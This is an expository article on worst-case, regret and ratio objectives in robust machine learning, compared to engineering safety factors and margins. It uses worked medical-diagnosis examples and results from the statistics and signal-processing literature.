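# Minimax and worst-case-ratio objectives in robust machine learning as safety margins

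## What a safety margin means for a learned model

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into predictions, and training usually means searching for the rule with the smallest average error on past examples. Minimax and worst-case-ratio objectives replace that average with a worst case. The developer specifies a range of conditions in which the model might be used, works out how badly each candidate rule could perform within that range, and picks the rule whose worst result is least bad. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) and then *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) compared two such objectives to the reserves of strength that engineers build into bridges and aircraft. The comparison holds only in part, and explaining where it holds requires some definitions from both fields.

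### Loss, risk and a change of hospital

Take a model that estimates, from a child's age, blood tests and ultrasound findings, whether the child has appendicitis. Write x for the findings, y for the true diagnosis and h for the model, so that h(x) is its prediction. A loss function L(h(x), y) gives each prediction a number according to how wrong it was; in the simplest version a wrong diagnosis costs 1 and a right one costs 0. The patients at a given hospital show certain combinations of findings and diagnoses with certain frequencies, and the full set of those frequencies is a distribution, P. The risk of the model is its expected loss under that distribution:

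R(h, P) = the expected value of L(h(X), Y) when the patient (X, Y) comes from P.

With the simple loss above, risk is the error rate. It depends on both the model and the distribution, so the same model can have a low risk in one hospital and a high risk in another.

Nobody knows P exactly, so developers use records of m past patients. From a class of candidate models, they choose the one with the lowest average loss on those records, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ). This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A law of large numbers justifies it. As m grows, the average loss on the records converges to the risk under the distribution that produced them, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the risk under any other distribution.

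In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) trained models on 430 children from a specialised children's hospital in Regensburg and tested them on 301 children from a general hospital in Düsseldorf. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen child with appendicitis above a randomly chosen child without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC of a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, fell from 0.96 in Regensburg to 0.85 in Düsseldorf.

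The two departments saw different groups of children. Doctors around Düsseldorf tended to refer a child once the diagnosis was fairly clear, and general surgeons there treated everyone aged 14 or over. Appendicitis accounted for 76.2% of the Düsseldorf cases, against 57.2% in Regensburg. The two departments also recorded ultrasound findings differently, and the Düsseldorf records lacked one of the model's inputs. A difference like this between the distributions of the training data and the data the model is used on is called a distribution shift. The higher share of sick children cannot by itself explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC compares one sick child with one healthy child, however many there are of each. The model's inputs for the sick or the healthy children must also have differed between the two cities.

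When the researchers added 80% of the Düsseldorf children to the training data, the forest's score rose by only 0.02, to 0.87 on the remaining fifth. That group had about 60 children and the score had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### Known and unknown probabilities

If the Düsseldorf doctors had known their own patient distribution in advance, developers could have corrected for the shift, for instance by giving more weight to the Regensburg patients who resembled Düsseldorf ones. Often nobody has that knowledge. Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or known too imprecisely to use. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the roulette table as an example of risk and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty. Uncertainty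 is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain, even if obtaining it is impractical. One example is uncertainty about the mix of patients at a hospital that has not yet installed the model.

The entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five technical meanings of "risk". Machine learning uses the fourth, an expected value, while "decision under risk" uses the fifth. From here on, risk means expected loss.

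Safety engineers try to reduce both risk and uncertainty. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and found that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain important features of them. Niklas Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), draws the stronger conclusion that an adequate concept of safety has to include reducing uncertainty as well as risk, since a concept limited to reducing risk cannot fully account for what engineers do.

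In a thought experiment by Hansson, a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that sinking is so unlikely that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and they recommend leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and it is hard to account for that possibility within the calculation itself.

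Some decision theorists reject the distinction. They hold that probabilities can express every uncertainty, so a developer should put a probability on each possible hospital and minimise the average risk across them. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge this view but keep the distinction. The disagreement matters because the case for a worst-case objective is strongest when any probabilities for the hospitals would be guesses, and much weaker when the developer has trustworthy ones.

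The engineers' definition of safety covers only outcomes severe enough to count as harm. Varshney kept that condition for machine learning and defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. By this definition, a news site choosing its top story has little need for a safety margin, because an error does little harm and the site can test on millions of clicks. In medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, however, errors do serious harm, and the few cases in which people use the model may not resemble the training cases.

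### Factors and margins in engineering

Möller and Hansson's four categories are inherently safe design, which removes a hazard; safety reserves, which add strength beyond the expected need; safe fail, which keeps a system harmless when it breaks down; and procedural safeguards, such as audits and training. Safety factors and safety margins are the two forms of reserve. A safety factor is the ratio of the largest load a structure can bear without failing to the load it is designed to carry. A safety margin is the difference between these two loads.

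Suppose an aircraft strut has a design load of 200 kilonewtons and breaks only above 330. Its safety factor is 330/200 = 1.65, and its safety margin is 330 − 200 = 130 kilonewtons. American airworthiness rules in the eCFR generally set the "ultimate load" at 1.5 times the "limit load", so the strut must withstand 300 kilonewtons. Its actual factor of 1.65 exceeds the required 1.5, which regulators set in advance.

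Institutions define the margin of safety differently. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines the limit load as the greatest load that a structure may experience in service under all expected conditions, and the margin of safety as the allowable load divided by the product of limit load and required factor, minus 1. For the strut, that gives 330/(200 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.10, so it is 10% stronger than required. Varshney and Alemzadeh mean the plain difference.

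According to Hansson, standard accounts of structural mechanics name five sources of failure that a safety factor should cover: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of a known failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with probabilities, but they tend to have little data on the extreme cases that matter. For example, two probability curves may fit measurements of a material's strength equally well through the middle of the range but disagree widely about the rare, very weak specimens. The last three sources usually can't be given a meaningful probability.

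### The translation into machine learning

Varshney and Alemzadeh let the symbol θ (theta) stand for whatever is unknown about the data that the model will meet. Each value of θ picks out one possible distribution, and R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under it. R*(θ) is the best attainable risk, meaning the risk of the model that a developer would choose if θ were known. A robust method then constrains or minimises one of two quantities:

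max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ), the counterpart of a safety factor;

max over θ of R(h, θ) − R*(θ), the counterpart of a safety margin.

The first is the largest risk ratio, and the second is the largest excess risk. "Max over θ" means taking the least favourable value across all the distributions under consideration. The unknown might be the share of sick patients, the rate of wrong labels in the records, or the kinds of patient who turn up.

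R*(θ) accounts for some places being harder than others for every model. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) moved models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, between collections of intensive-care records. A convolutional neural network trained on Swiss records had an AUROC of 0.665 on one American collection, MIMIC-IV, and 0.610 on another, eICU. Networks of the same type with full local training also did worse on eICU, reaching 0.702 there and 0.750 on MIMIC-IV. The Swiss network's shortfall against them was therefore similar on both collections, at 0.085 on MIMIC-IV and 0.092 on eICU. AUROC is not a loss, and a locally trained network is only a stand-in for the best possible model, but the comparison still separates the effect of the move from the difficulty of the destination.

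An invented example illustrates the two formulas. A hospital must choose one of three cut-offs for an appendicitis test score. The share of children who are sick, θ, can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. For each cut-off, the fraction of sick children missed and the fraction of healthy children wrongly flagged stay the same wherever the hospital is.

| Cut-off | Sick children missed | Healthy children flagged | Error rate at θ = 20% | Error rate at θ = 80% | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
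|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 15 points |
| Middle | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 1.2 | 2 points |
| High | 30% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 15 points |

If the training data come from a hospital where 20% of the children are sick, ERM selects the high cut-off, which has an error rate of 10% there. At a hospital where 80% are sick, the same cut-off has an error rate of 25%, while the low one would have a rate of 10%. The middle cut-off is best under both formulas. It makes 2 more errors per hundred children at the training hospital than the high cut-off does, much as a thicker strut adds weight on every flight.

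More records from the training hospital would not change ERM's choice, because they would only make the estimate of the risk at θ = 20% more precise. ERM's objective includes neither the risks at other values of θ nor R*(θ). If θ had a single known value, R*(θ) would be a constant, and minimising the ratio, the difference or the risk would select the same model. The formulas select a different model from ERM only because they take the maximum over several distributions, whose best attainable risks may differ.

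Varshney and Alemzadeh describe two further gaps in ERM that remain even without a shift. First, some regions of the input space may have almost no training data, so predictions there depend on the assumptions built into the class of models. They encountered this at IBM when predicting which employees would resign. The data might include a single employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody comparable. Second, a model is used on a finite number of cases, and its error rate on those cases can be well above its average. A diagnostic model with a true error rate of 10% that is used on only ten patients has about a 7% chance of being wrong on three or more of them.

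### Where the analogy is loose

An engineering safety factor divides the load at which a strut breaks by the load it carries. The risk ratio divides a model's risk by R*(θ), the lowest risk any model could achieve under the same distribution, and neither of these risks marks a point of failure. The scales also run in opposite directions. A larger safety factor means more reserve, with none left at 1, whereas 1 is the lowest and best possible value of the risk ratio. A closer counterpart to the safety factor would divide the highest risk that patients could tolerate by the model's actual risk. R*(θ) is not that tolerable level, and a bound relative to it may or may not limit harm.

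Constraining the risk ratio is also closer to engineering practice than minimising it. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) tentatively classify the use of safety factors as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option once it is good enough. Their example is the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Four seconds would be safer, but three are safe enough and let the driver attend to other things. Similarly, a developer can require the risk ratio to stay below 1.5 everywhere, then choose the model with the lowest average error among those that pass. Minimising the ratio goes further than engineers normally do, since they don't build wings to be as strong as possible.

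Extra steel resists an overload whatever caused it, so it gives some protection even against causes no one thought of, whereas the maximum over θ protects only against the distributions someone has put into the set. Hansson's fourth source of failure, the unknown mechanism, can lie entirely outside that set.

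## Choosing what to minimise: worst-case risk, difference or ratio

In the appendicitis example, the middle cut-off has the smallest worst-case ratio, difference and error rate. Its worst-case error rate is 12%, against 25% for the other two cut-offs. All three criteria lead to the same choice because the example is symmetrical, with a best attainable risk of 10% at both ends of the range. When some hospitals are harder than others for every model, each criterion can lead to a different model, and the developer has to decide what sort of bad outcome to guard against.

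### One formula for the three criteria

Call the set of distributions over which the developer takes the worst case the uncertainty set, U. Each criterion is then a version of the same problem:

minimise over h the maximum over P in U of (R(h, P) − a_P) / b_P.

The developer subtracts an allowance a_P from the model's risk under P, and divides what remains by a unit of measurement b_P.

| Criterion | a_P | b_P | Quantity whose maximum the developer minimises |
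|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case risk | 0 | 1 | R(h, P) |
| Difference | R*(P) | 1 | R(h, P) − R*(P), the excess risk |
| Ratio | 0 | R*(P) | R(h, P) / R*(P), the risk ratio |

Machine-learning papers usually call minimising the worst-case risk distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and many call the excess risk, R − R*, "regret". Minimising the largest ratio, R/R*, selects the same model as minimising the largest excess risk as a percentage of the best attainable risk, R*, because R/R* − 1 = (R − R*)/R*.

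Minimising worst-case risk, difference or ratio selects the same model whenever R*(P) has the same positive value for every distribution P in U, just as it does with a single known distribution. The three criteria can select different models only when some distributions in U are harder than others, meaning that their R*(P) is higher.

The three objectives respond differently when a hospital changes how it measures the outcome. Suppose the loss is squared error and one hospital starts using a noisier instrument. The extra random noise adds its variance to every model's risk R there, and to R*. The difference R − R* stays the same, the ratio R/R* moves towards 1, and the worst-case risk may rise. If the hospital instead switches from kilograms to grams, R, R* and their difference all become a million times larger, but the ratio stays the same. The difference therefore suits distributions that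 vary in unavoidable noise, and the ratio suits distributions that vary in scale.

### From Wald to the ratio

Worst-case risk is the oldest of the three. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered a statistician who knows only that the true distribution belongs to a given class. One of his examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a sample, without knowing how much of it is defective. Wald called the rule with the smallest worst-case risk a minimax solution, and showed that the problem has the form of a two-player zero-sum game in which the statistician picks the rule and an imagined opponent picks the distribution.

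MDWiki's *Leonard Jimmie Savage* dates the difference criterion, under the name "minimax regret", to 1951, the year Savage published *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) distinguishes "negative income", which is what a decision costs, from "loss", which is how much worse the decision turned out than the best one available in the same circumstances. A farmer who does as well as anyone could in a drought therefore has a negative income but no loss. By the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage had come to count minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics, and he held that a decision-maker should work from personal probabilities instead.

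The ratio came from signal processing, where Meir Feder and Neri Merhav proposed it for hypothesis testing in 2002. Bell and Kochman (2020), in *On Universality and Training in Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain the problem with using worst-case risk instead. A receiver has to decide whether a measurement contains only noise, with an average of zero, or also a signal that moves the average to some unknown value. The signal can be arbitrarily weak, and no test can detect a signal of vanishing strength. Every test therefore has the same worst case, which is no better than guessing, so comparing worst-case risks can't show that one test is better than another.

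Feder and Merhav divided each test's error probability by that of the best test for someone who knew the signal. When the signal is very weak, both probabilities are close to one half and their ratio is close to 1, so the largest ratios occur at signals that a good test could have detected. Bell and Kochman call this "a partial remedy". Two tests with the same ratio at the critical signal strength count as equally good, even if one of them does better at other strengths. Worst-case risk and the difference share that defect, because a maximum doesn't reflect how well a test does on distributions that don't attain it. Bell and Kochman set a stronger requirement, that a test be minimax among all signals above a given strength, for every choice of that strength. Such a test exists for their main problem, where the strength of the signal alone determines how hard it is to detect, but few problems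 in machine learning can be ordered by difficulty so simply.

### How a noisy distribution takes over the maximum

The clearest argument against worst-case risk is a small example in Agarwal and Zhang's *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). The task is to predict a number between 0 and 1 with squared error loss, and the class contains only two models, one that always guesses 0.3 and one that always guesses 0.6. Under the distribution P₁ the number is always 0.1. Under P₂ it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25.

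Under P₁ the risk is the squared distance from 0.1, which is 0.04 for the guess of 0.3 and 0.25 for the guess of 0.6. Under P₂ the risk is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean, which is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 for the guess of 0.3 and 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 for the guess of 0.6.

| Guess | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Worst-case risk | Largest difference | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
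| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 6.25 |

Minimising worst-case risk gives 0.6, while minimising the worst-case difference or ratio gives 0.3. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the risk by 0.03 under P₂ but raises it by 0.21 under P₁.

The cause is the 0.25 of variance in P₂, which no guess can remove and which gives P₂ the higher risk for every guess below about 0.61. Throughout that range the maximum depends on P₂ alone, so DRO favours any guess that lowers the risk under P₂, however slightly, no matter how much it raises the risk under P₁, until P₁ becomes the worst case. Subtracting R* removes the 0.25 and leaves only the part of the risk that depends on the choice of model.

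The same difference appears in the guarantees. Suppose several normal distributions have the same mean but different variances, and a model estimates that mean from a finite sample. For the model that minimises worst-case excess risk, Agarwal and Zhang bound the risk under each distribution by that distribution's own variance plus a term for the limited data. Their corresponding bound for DRO allows the risk under every distribution to be as high as the largest variance in the set. They conclude that DRO is reasonable when the distributions have similar noise levels.

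Worst-case risk counts unavoidable errors, which still hurt people. That harm may be a reason not to use any model under P₂, but it doesn't help in choosing between 0.3 and 0.6, since both include the unavoidable 0.25.

### Three models and three winners

Agarwal and Zhang then give a second example that goes against their own method. It has three models, here called A, B and C, with the risks shown in the table below. In the paper, C's risk under P₁ is 0.5 plus a small number, taken as 0.01 in the table.

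| Model | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Worst-case risk | Largest difference | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | infinite |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | infinite |

Minimising the worst-case risk selects C, minimising the worst-case difference selects B by a margin of 0.01, and minimising the worst-case ratio selects A, provided we count A's 0/0 under P₁ as 1.

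Agarwal and Zhang think C is arguably the right choice, which seems right. Its risk is 0.01 higher than B's under P₁ but 0.5 lower under P₂. Minimising the worst-case difference selects B instead because of A. Nobody would want to use A, which has the worst possible risk under P₂, but its risk of zero under P₁ makes R*(P₁) zero. B and C both exceed that benchmark by about 0.5, so the 0.01 gap between them under P₁ determines the choice.

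If the developer deletes A, the best attainable risk under P₁ rises to 0.5. C's largest excess risk falls from 0.51 to 0.01 while B's stays at 0.5, so minimising the difference now selects C. Minimising the ratio also selects C, whose largest ratio is 1.02, compared with 2.25 for B. C's worst-case risk is lower than B's with or without A, because a model's worst-case risk doesn't depend on which other models are in the class.

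This reversal is an old worry about minimax regret. One objection Savage lists is that the minimax rule does not generate a simple ordering of the options. The problem matters in practice in machine learning because developers often enlarge their model classes. A larger class may contain a model that does very well on one distribution and very badly on the rest, perhaps because it overfits, and that model can change the choice between two others even if it is not a serious candidate itself.

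The ratio has a more basic problem when R*(P₁) is zero. A model with a risk of one in a million under P₁ then has an infinite ratio, as does a model that is wrong half the time. Minimising the worst-case ratio therefore leaves only models with zero risk under P₁, however badly they perform under other distributions.

The constant-guess example breaks down in the same way if the class contains every guess from 0 to 1. Minimising worst-case risk then gives 0.5, the mean of the noisy distribution. Minimising the worst-case difference gives 0.3, halfway between the two means, with an excess risk of 0.04 under each distribution. Minimising the worst-case ratio forces the choice of 0.1, the only guess with zero risk under P₁, even though its risk under P₂ is 0.41 and 0.25 was attainable. With only two guesses in the class, the ratio seemed the most sensible of the three criteria.

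A best attainable risk of zero is not unusual, because a developer who estimates R* from the training data will get zero with any network large enough to fit those data perfectly.

### A classifier that doesn't know how common the disease is

A less artificial case has one unknown, the share of patients who are sick. Suppose a test gives a score x. Among sick patients the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and among healthy patients a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The model flags anyone whose score is above a threshold t. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the test misses a fraction Φ(t − 1) of the sick and wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Φ(t + 1) of the healthy. If a share π of the patients is sick, the error rate is

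R(t, π) = π Φ(t − 1) + (1 − π) (1 − Φ(t + 1)).

A developer who knew π would put the threshold at the score where sick and healthy patients are equally common, t = ½ ln((1 − π)/π). At the hospital where 10% of patients are sick, this threshold is 1.10 and the error rate is 7.0%. The hospital where half the patients are sick is harder, with a threshold of 0 and an error rate of 15.9%.

Now let the share be anything from 10% to 50%. Only the two ends matter, because the error rate is linear in π. Between 0 and 1.10, raising the threshold lowers the error rate at the 10% end and raises it at the 50% end, so the largest difference is smallest where the excess risks at the two ends are equal:

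R(t, 0.5) − 0.159 = R(t, 0.1) − 0.070, which gives t ≈ 0.46.

Minimising the worst-case ratio means setting R(t, 0.5)/0.159 equal to R(t, 0.1)/0.070, which gives t ≈ 0.56. Minimising worst-case risk gives t = 0. At that threshold the model misses 15.9% of the sick and wrongly flags 15.9% of the healthy, so the error rate is the same whatever share of people are sick. A lower threshold would raise the error rate when 10% are sick, and a higher one would raise it when 50% are.

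| Threshold | Selected by | Sick missed | Healthy flagged | Error rate at 10% | Error rate at 50% | Largest difference | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worst-case risk | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 8.9 points | 2.26 |
| 0.46 | Difference | 29.4% | 7.2% | 9.5% | 18.3% | 2.5 points | 1.35 |
| 0.56 | Ratio | 33.1% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 19.5% | 3.6 points | 1.23 |
| 1.10 | Fitting at a 10% share | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 27.9% | 12.0 points | 1.76 |

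(The last two columns use unrounded error rates.)

The threshold that minimises worst-case risk is also the ordinary best threshold when 50% of patients are sick. For the difference, that share is about 29%, and for the ratio it is about 24%. Minimising worst-case risk means planning for the hardest hospital and ignoring the others. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.46 adds about 25 errors per thousand patients at the hardest hospital and removes 64 per thousand at the easiest.

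None of these thresholds is suitable for a disease that is dangerous to miss. The one selected by the ratio misses a third of sick people because the loss function weights missed cases and false alarms equally. The remedy is to weight missed cases more heavily, since none of the three criteria can correct a loss function that misrepresents how harmful each error is.

Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, trained neural networks on the same principle. In their plot of risk against the share of one class, every fixed classifier is a straight line. The lowest attainable risk is an arched curve below these lines, and a classifier that is optimal for some share touches the curve at that share. When every correct decision has the same loss, the classifier that minimises worst-case risk is the horizontal line touching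 the top of the curve. The difference criterion instead gives the line that touches the curve and has equal gaps above it at the two ends.

If the share can be anything from 0 to 100%, every patient is sick at one end of the curve and healthy at the other. A classifier designed for either case would never be wrong. So if correct decisions have the same loss for each class, R* is the same at both ends, and minimising the difference selects the same classifier as minimising worst-case risk. In the example above, the difference threshold would go back to 0. The ratio would have no usable answer, because its denominator would be zero at both ends.

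As expected, the worst-case-risk network and the difference network both had a largest excess risk of 0.029 on a set of handwritten digits, where any error had a loss of 1 and any correct answer had a loss of 0. The result was very different on an insurance company's mailing list, where a letter to someone who would buy a policy earned 17 and a letter to anyone else cost 1.

| Network for the insurance mailing | Largest cost per customer | Largest excess over the best classifier |
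|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.76 | 2.78 |
| Training on rebalanced classes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Difference | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.02 | 16.32 |

In the worst case for a mailing, nobody wants the product, so the network trained to minimise worst-case risk limited the loss by sending almost no letters. If every customer had been a buyer, it would have missed 16.32 of the 17 available per customer. The network trained to minimise the worst-case difference avoided this, but rebalancing the training data so that both classes counted equally did nearly as well.

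Across all eight data sets, the difference network had the lowest maximum excess risk and the worst-case-risk network had the lowest maximum risk, though the two tied on the digits. Each network did best on the quantity it was trained to minimise, so the experiments show that the training worked but leave open which quantity a developer should want. The results also cover shares from 0 to 100%. If the shares vary over a narrower range, a network trained against the full range can protect less than one that ignores the uncertainty.

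Researchers have also continued to develop the worst-case-risk version. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* starts from classifiers that have the same risk for every class, as the threshold of 0 does, and limits the class proportions so that an implausible mix of classes can't determine the result. *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* minimises the largest risk for any class with a method that developers can add to a network they have already trained.

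### The case for the ratio

Yonina Eldar and Neri Merhav wrote two reports in 2003 on recovering a signal from noisy measurements when its statistical properties are uncertain. *A Competitive Minimax Approach to Robust Estimation in Linear Models* (Eldar and Merhav, 2003) proposed minimising the worst-case difference between an estimator's error and the best attainable error, because minimising the worst-case error itself is too cautious. Five months later, *Robust Linear Estimation Under a Minimax MSE-Ratio Criterion* (Eldar and Merhav, 2003) argued that the difference could also mislead, because how much an excess error matters depends on its size relative to the best attainable error.

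An extra risk of 0.01 doubles the risk where the lowest attainable risk was 0.01, and raises it by about 3% where the lowest was 0.3. Minimising the largest difference treats the two increases as equal. Signal-processing engineers tend to measure errors in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which equal ratios are equal distances. On that scale, the first increase is 3 decibels and the second is about 0.14.

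A case with one number shows how the choice affects an estimator. A receiver sees y, the sum of a signal and some noise. The noise has variance 1, and the signal has a variance v somewhere between 1 and 7. The receiver multiplies y by a factor d to estimate the signal, using a smaller d when the signal is weak and most of y is noise. The mean squared error is v(1 − d)² + d². With v known, the best factor is v/(v + 1), and the best attainable error is also v/(v + 1). Eldar and Merhav's formulas then give these results:

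| Criterion | Factor d | Equivalent to assuming v = | Error if v = 1 (best: 0.500) | Error if v = 7 (best: 0.875) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case risk | 0.875 | 7 | 0.781 | 0.875 |
| Difference | 0.750 | 3 | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| Ratio | 0.726 | 2.65 | 0.602 | 1.053 |

Minimising worst-case risk again favours the hardest case, which here is the strongest signal, because a stronger signal allows larger errors. Of the three objectives, the ratio most favours the weak signal, where the attainable error is lower.

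Eldar and Merhav simulated correlated signals of ten values and averaged the error over 1,000 draws of the noise. For comparison, they included a "plug-in" estimator, which estimates the signal's properties from the data and then treats the estimate as exact. In the first report, the worst-case-risk estimator did worse than the plug-in, and the difference estimator could beat both. In the second, the ratio estimator gave a significant further improvement when the noise was strong or moderate, and came close to the error of an estimator that knew the signal's properties. These are average errors on one kind of signal, with the width of the uncertainty range set by hand. They are good evidence that minimising worst-case risk can be too cautious, but weaker evidence that the ratio is generally better than the difference.

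### The case against it

A weakness of the ratio is that an easy distribution can determine its maximum, just as a noisy distribution can determine the maximum risk.

The disease example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the lower end of the range falls from a 10% share of sick patients to 1%. The best attainable error rate there is 0.95%, barely below the 1% that a model would get by calling everyone healthy. Minimising worst-case risk still gives a threshold of 0, and minimising the worst-case difference raises the threshold only from 0.46 to 0.63. Minimising the worst-case ratio raises it from 0.56 to 1.24, at which the model misses 60% of the sick and has an error rate of 30% at the hospital where half the patients are sick. The threshold has to be this high to keep the error rate at the hospital with 1% sick patients down to 1.8%, about 1.9 times the best attainable.

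A patient at the hospital with harder cases could fairly object to using the ratio. Raising the error rate from 1% to 2% harms one more person in a hundred, and so does raising it from 30% to 31%. If errors do the same harm everywhere, the difference measures the added harm correctly, while the ratio gives extra weight to people who are easy to diagnose. The decibel argument for ratios works for signals because their scale is often arbitrary, but a count of wrong diagnoses has a fixed scale.

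The ratio also needs a loss with a meaningful zero. In the insurance mailing, profits count as negative costs, so risks can be negative and their ratio is meaningless. Adding a large enough constant to every loss would make the risks positive, but the ratios would then depend on the constant.

A developer can soften the problem of small denominators by putting a floor under them. In the general formula, this means setting a_P to R*(P) and b_P to the larger of R*(P) and a fixed value c. Distributions with R*(P) below c then all have the same unit, as they do under the difference, while harder ones keep their own. With a floor of 5%, the threshold in the disease example falls from 1.24 to about 0.87. In the example with models A, B and C, the objective still selects A with a floor of 0.1, but selects B with a floor of 0.4. The developer therefore has to choose the floor by judging when an error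 rate is low enough that further improvement stops mattering.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

Worst-case risk fits best when total harm is what matters and the distributions have similar noise levels. It is also the only one of the three that directly measures how bad things could get, which is what a regulator is likely to ask. Excess risk can be zero on every distribution while the error rate is terrible on all of them, if the task is hard enough. With worst-case risk, the developer also doesn't have to estimate R*(P) for each distribution.

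The difference, or regret, is the better default when the distributions contain different amounts of unavoidable error and a unit of loss means the same in all of them, as with wrong diagnoses per thousand patients. It measures the extra loss from not knowing which distribution will occur. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) applies it to a population that has changed since someone last made decisions about its members. The largest regret consistent with the old and new populations bounds the extra loss from leaving the decisions unchanged. That bound can be above zero even when the two populations look identical, since individuals may have changed places within them. A decision-maker who finds the bound too pessimistic can use a weighted average of the largest and smallest possible regret.

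The ratio suits problems in which losses differ in scale between distributions, for instance because some signals are a hundred times stronger than others, and in which the best attainable risk is well above zero under every distribution. In one variant, Agarwal and Zhang divide the excess risk under P by a measure of how heavily the developer must reweight the training examples to imitate P. This sets a stricter standard for the model under distributions close to the training data, where the data are more informative.

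A developer can also combine criteria by minimising one quantity while setting a limit on another. Agarwal and Zhang interpret *invariant risk minimisation*, a training method from 2019, as minimising the average risk on the pooled data while requiring the excess risk in each environment to stay below a limit.

For the disease test, a hospital group might refuse any error rate above 19%, whatever the share of sick patients. The difference threshold of 0.46 passes, with a largest error rate of 18.3%, and the ratio threshold of 0.56 fails, with 19.5%. If the limit were 15%, no threshold would pass and the group would need a more informative test. At a hospital where half the patients are sick, even the best threshold misclassifies 15.9% of patients.

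## Choosing the set of plausible distributions and its size

All three criteria take a maximum over the uncertainty set U, and the choice of U can matter more than the choice of criterion. In the disease example, lowering the bottom of the range for the share of sick patients from 10% to 1% moved the ratio threshold further than any change of criterion did. A developer choosing U has to decide what kind of change to allow for, such as a new mix of patients or noisier measurements, and then how large a change.

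### Known groups and their mixtures

The simplest set is a list of distributions P₁, …, P_K, for instance one for each hospital that supplied data. A new hospital will rarely match any of them exactly, so developers usually add every mixture of these distributions. A mixture draws a share q₁ of its patients from P₁, a share q₂ from P₂ and so on, with the shares adding up to 1. Group DRO minimises the worst-case risk over this set.

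There are infinitely many mixtures, but the developer only has to check the K listed groups. For risk, this follows because the risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the risks on its parts:

R(h, mixture) = q₁R(h, P₁) + … + q_K R(h, P_K).

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The best attainable risk behaves differently, because a mixture has to make do with one model for all its patients, while each group on its own could have the model that suits it best. Therefore

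R*(mixture) ≥ q₁R*(P₁) + … + q_K R*(P_K),

which means that R* is a concave function of the shares. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the excess risk on the mixture is at most the weighted average of the groups' excess risks, and so at most the largest of them. In other words, the difference is convex in the shares, and a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove the result for squared-error risk and for excess risk in their Theorem 3.

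Their theorem leaves out the ratio, but the same argument works when every best attainable risk is positive. Let ρ be the largest risk ratio on the list, so that R(h, P_k) ≤ ρR*(P_k) for every group. Taking the weighted average of both sides gives

R(h, mixture) ≤ ρ(q₁R*(P₁) + … + q_K R*(P_K)) ≤ ρR*(mixture),

so no mixture has a ratio above ρ. Mathematicians call a function with this property quasiconvex.

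The disease example shows that a threshold's excess error can be much lower at a mixture than at the corners. An equal mix of the 10% hospital and the 50% hospital gives a hospital where 30% of patients are sick. The difference threshold of 0.46 has an excess error rate of 2.5 points at each original hospital. At the mixed hospital its error rate is 13.9%, which is also the best any threshold achieves there. The best attainable rates at the two original hospitals average only 11.4%.

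Mixtures do not extrapolate beyond the listed hospitals, so this set excludes a hospital where 60% of patients are sick, as well as one that records ultrasound findings in a way that none of the listed hospitals does.

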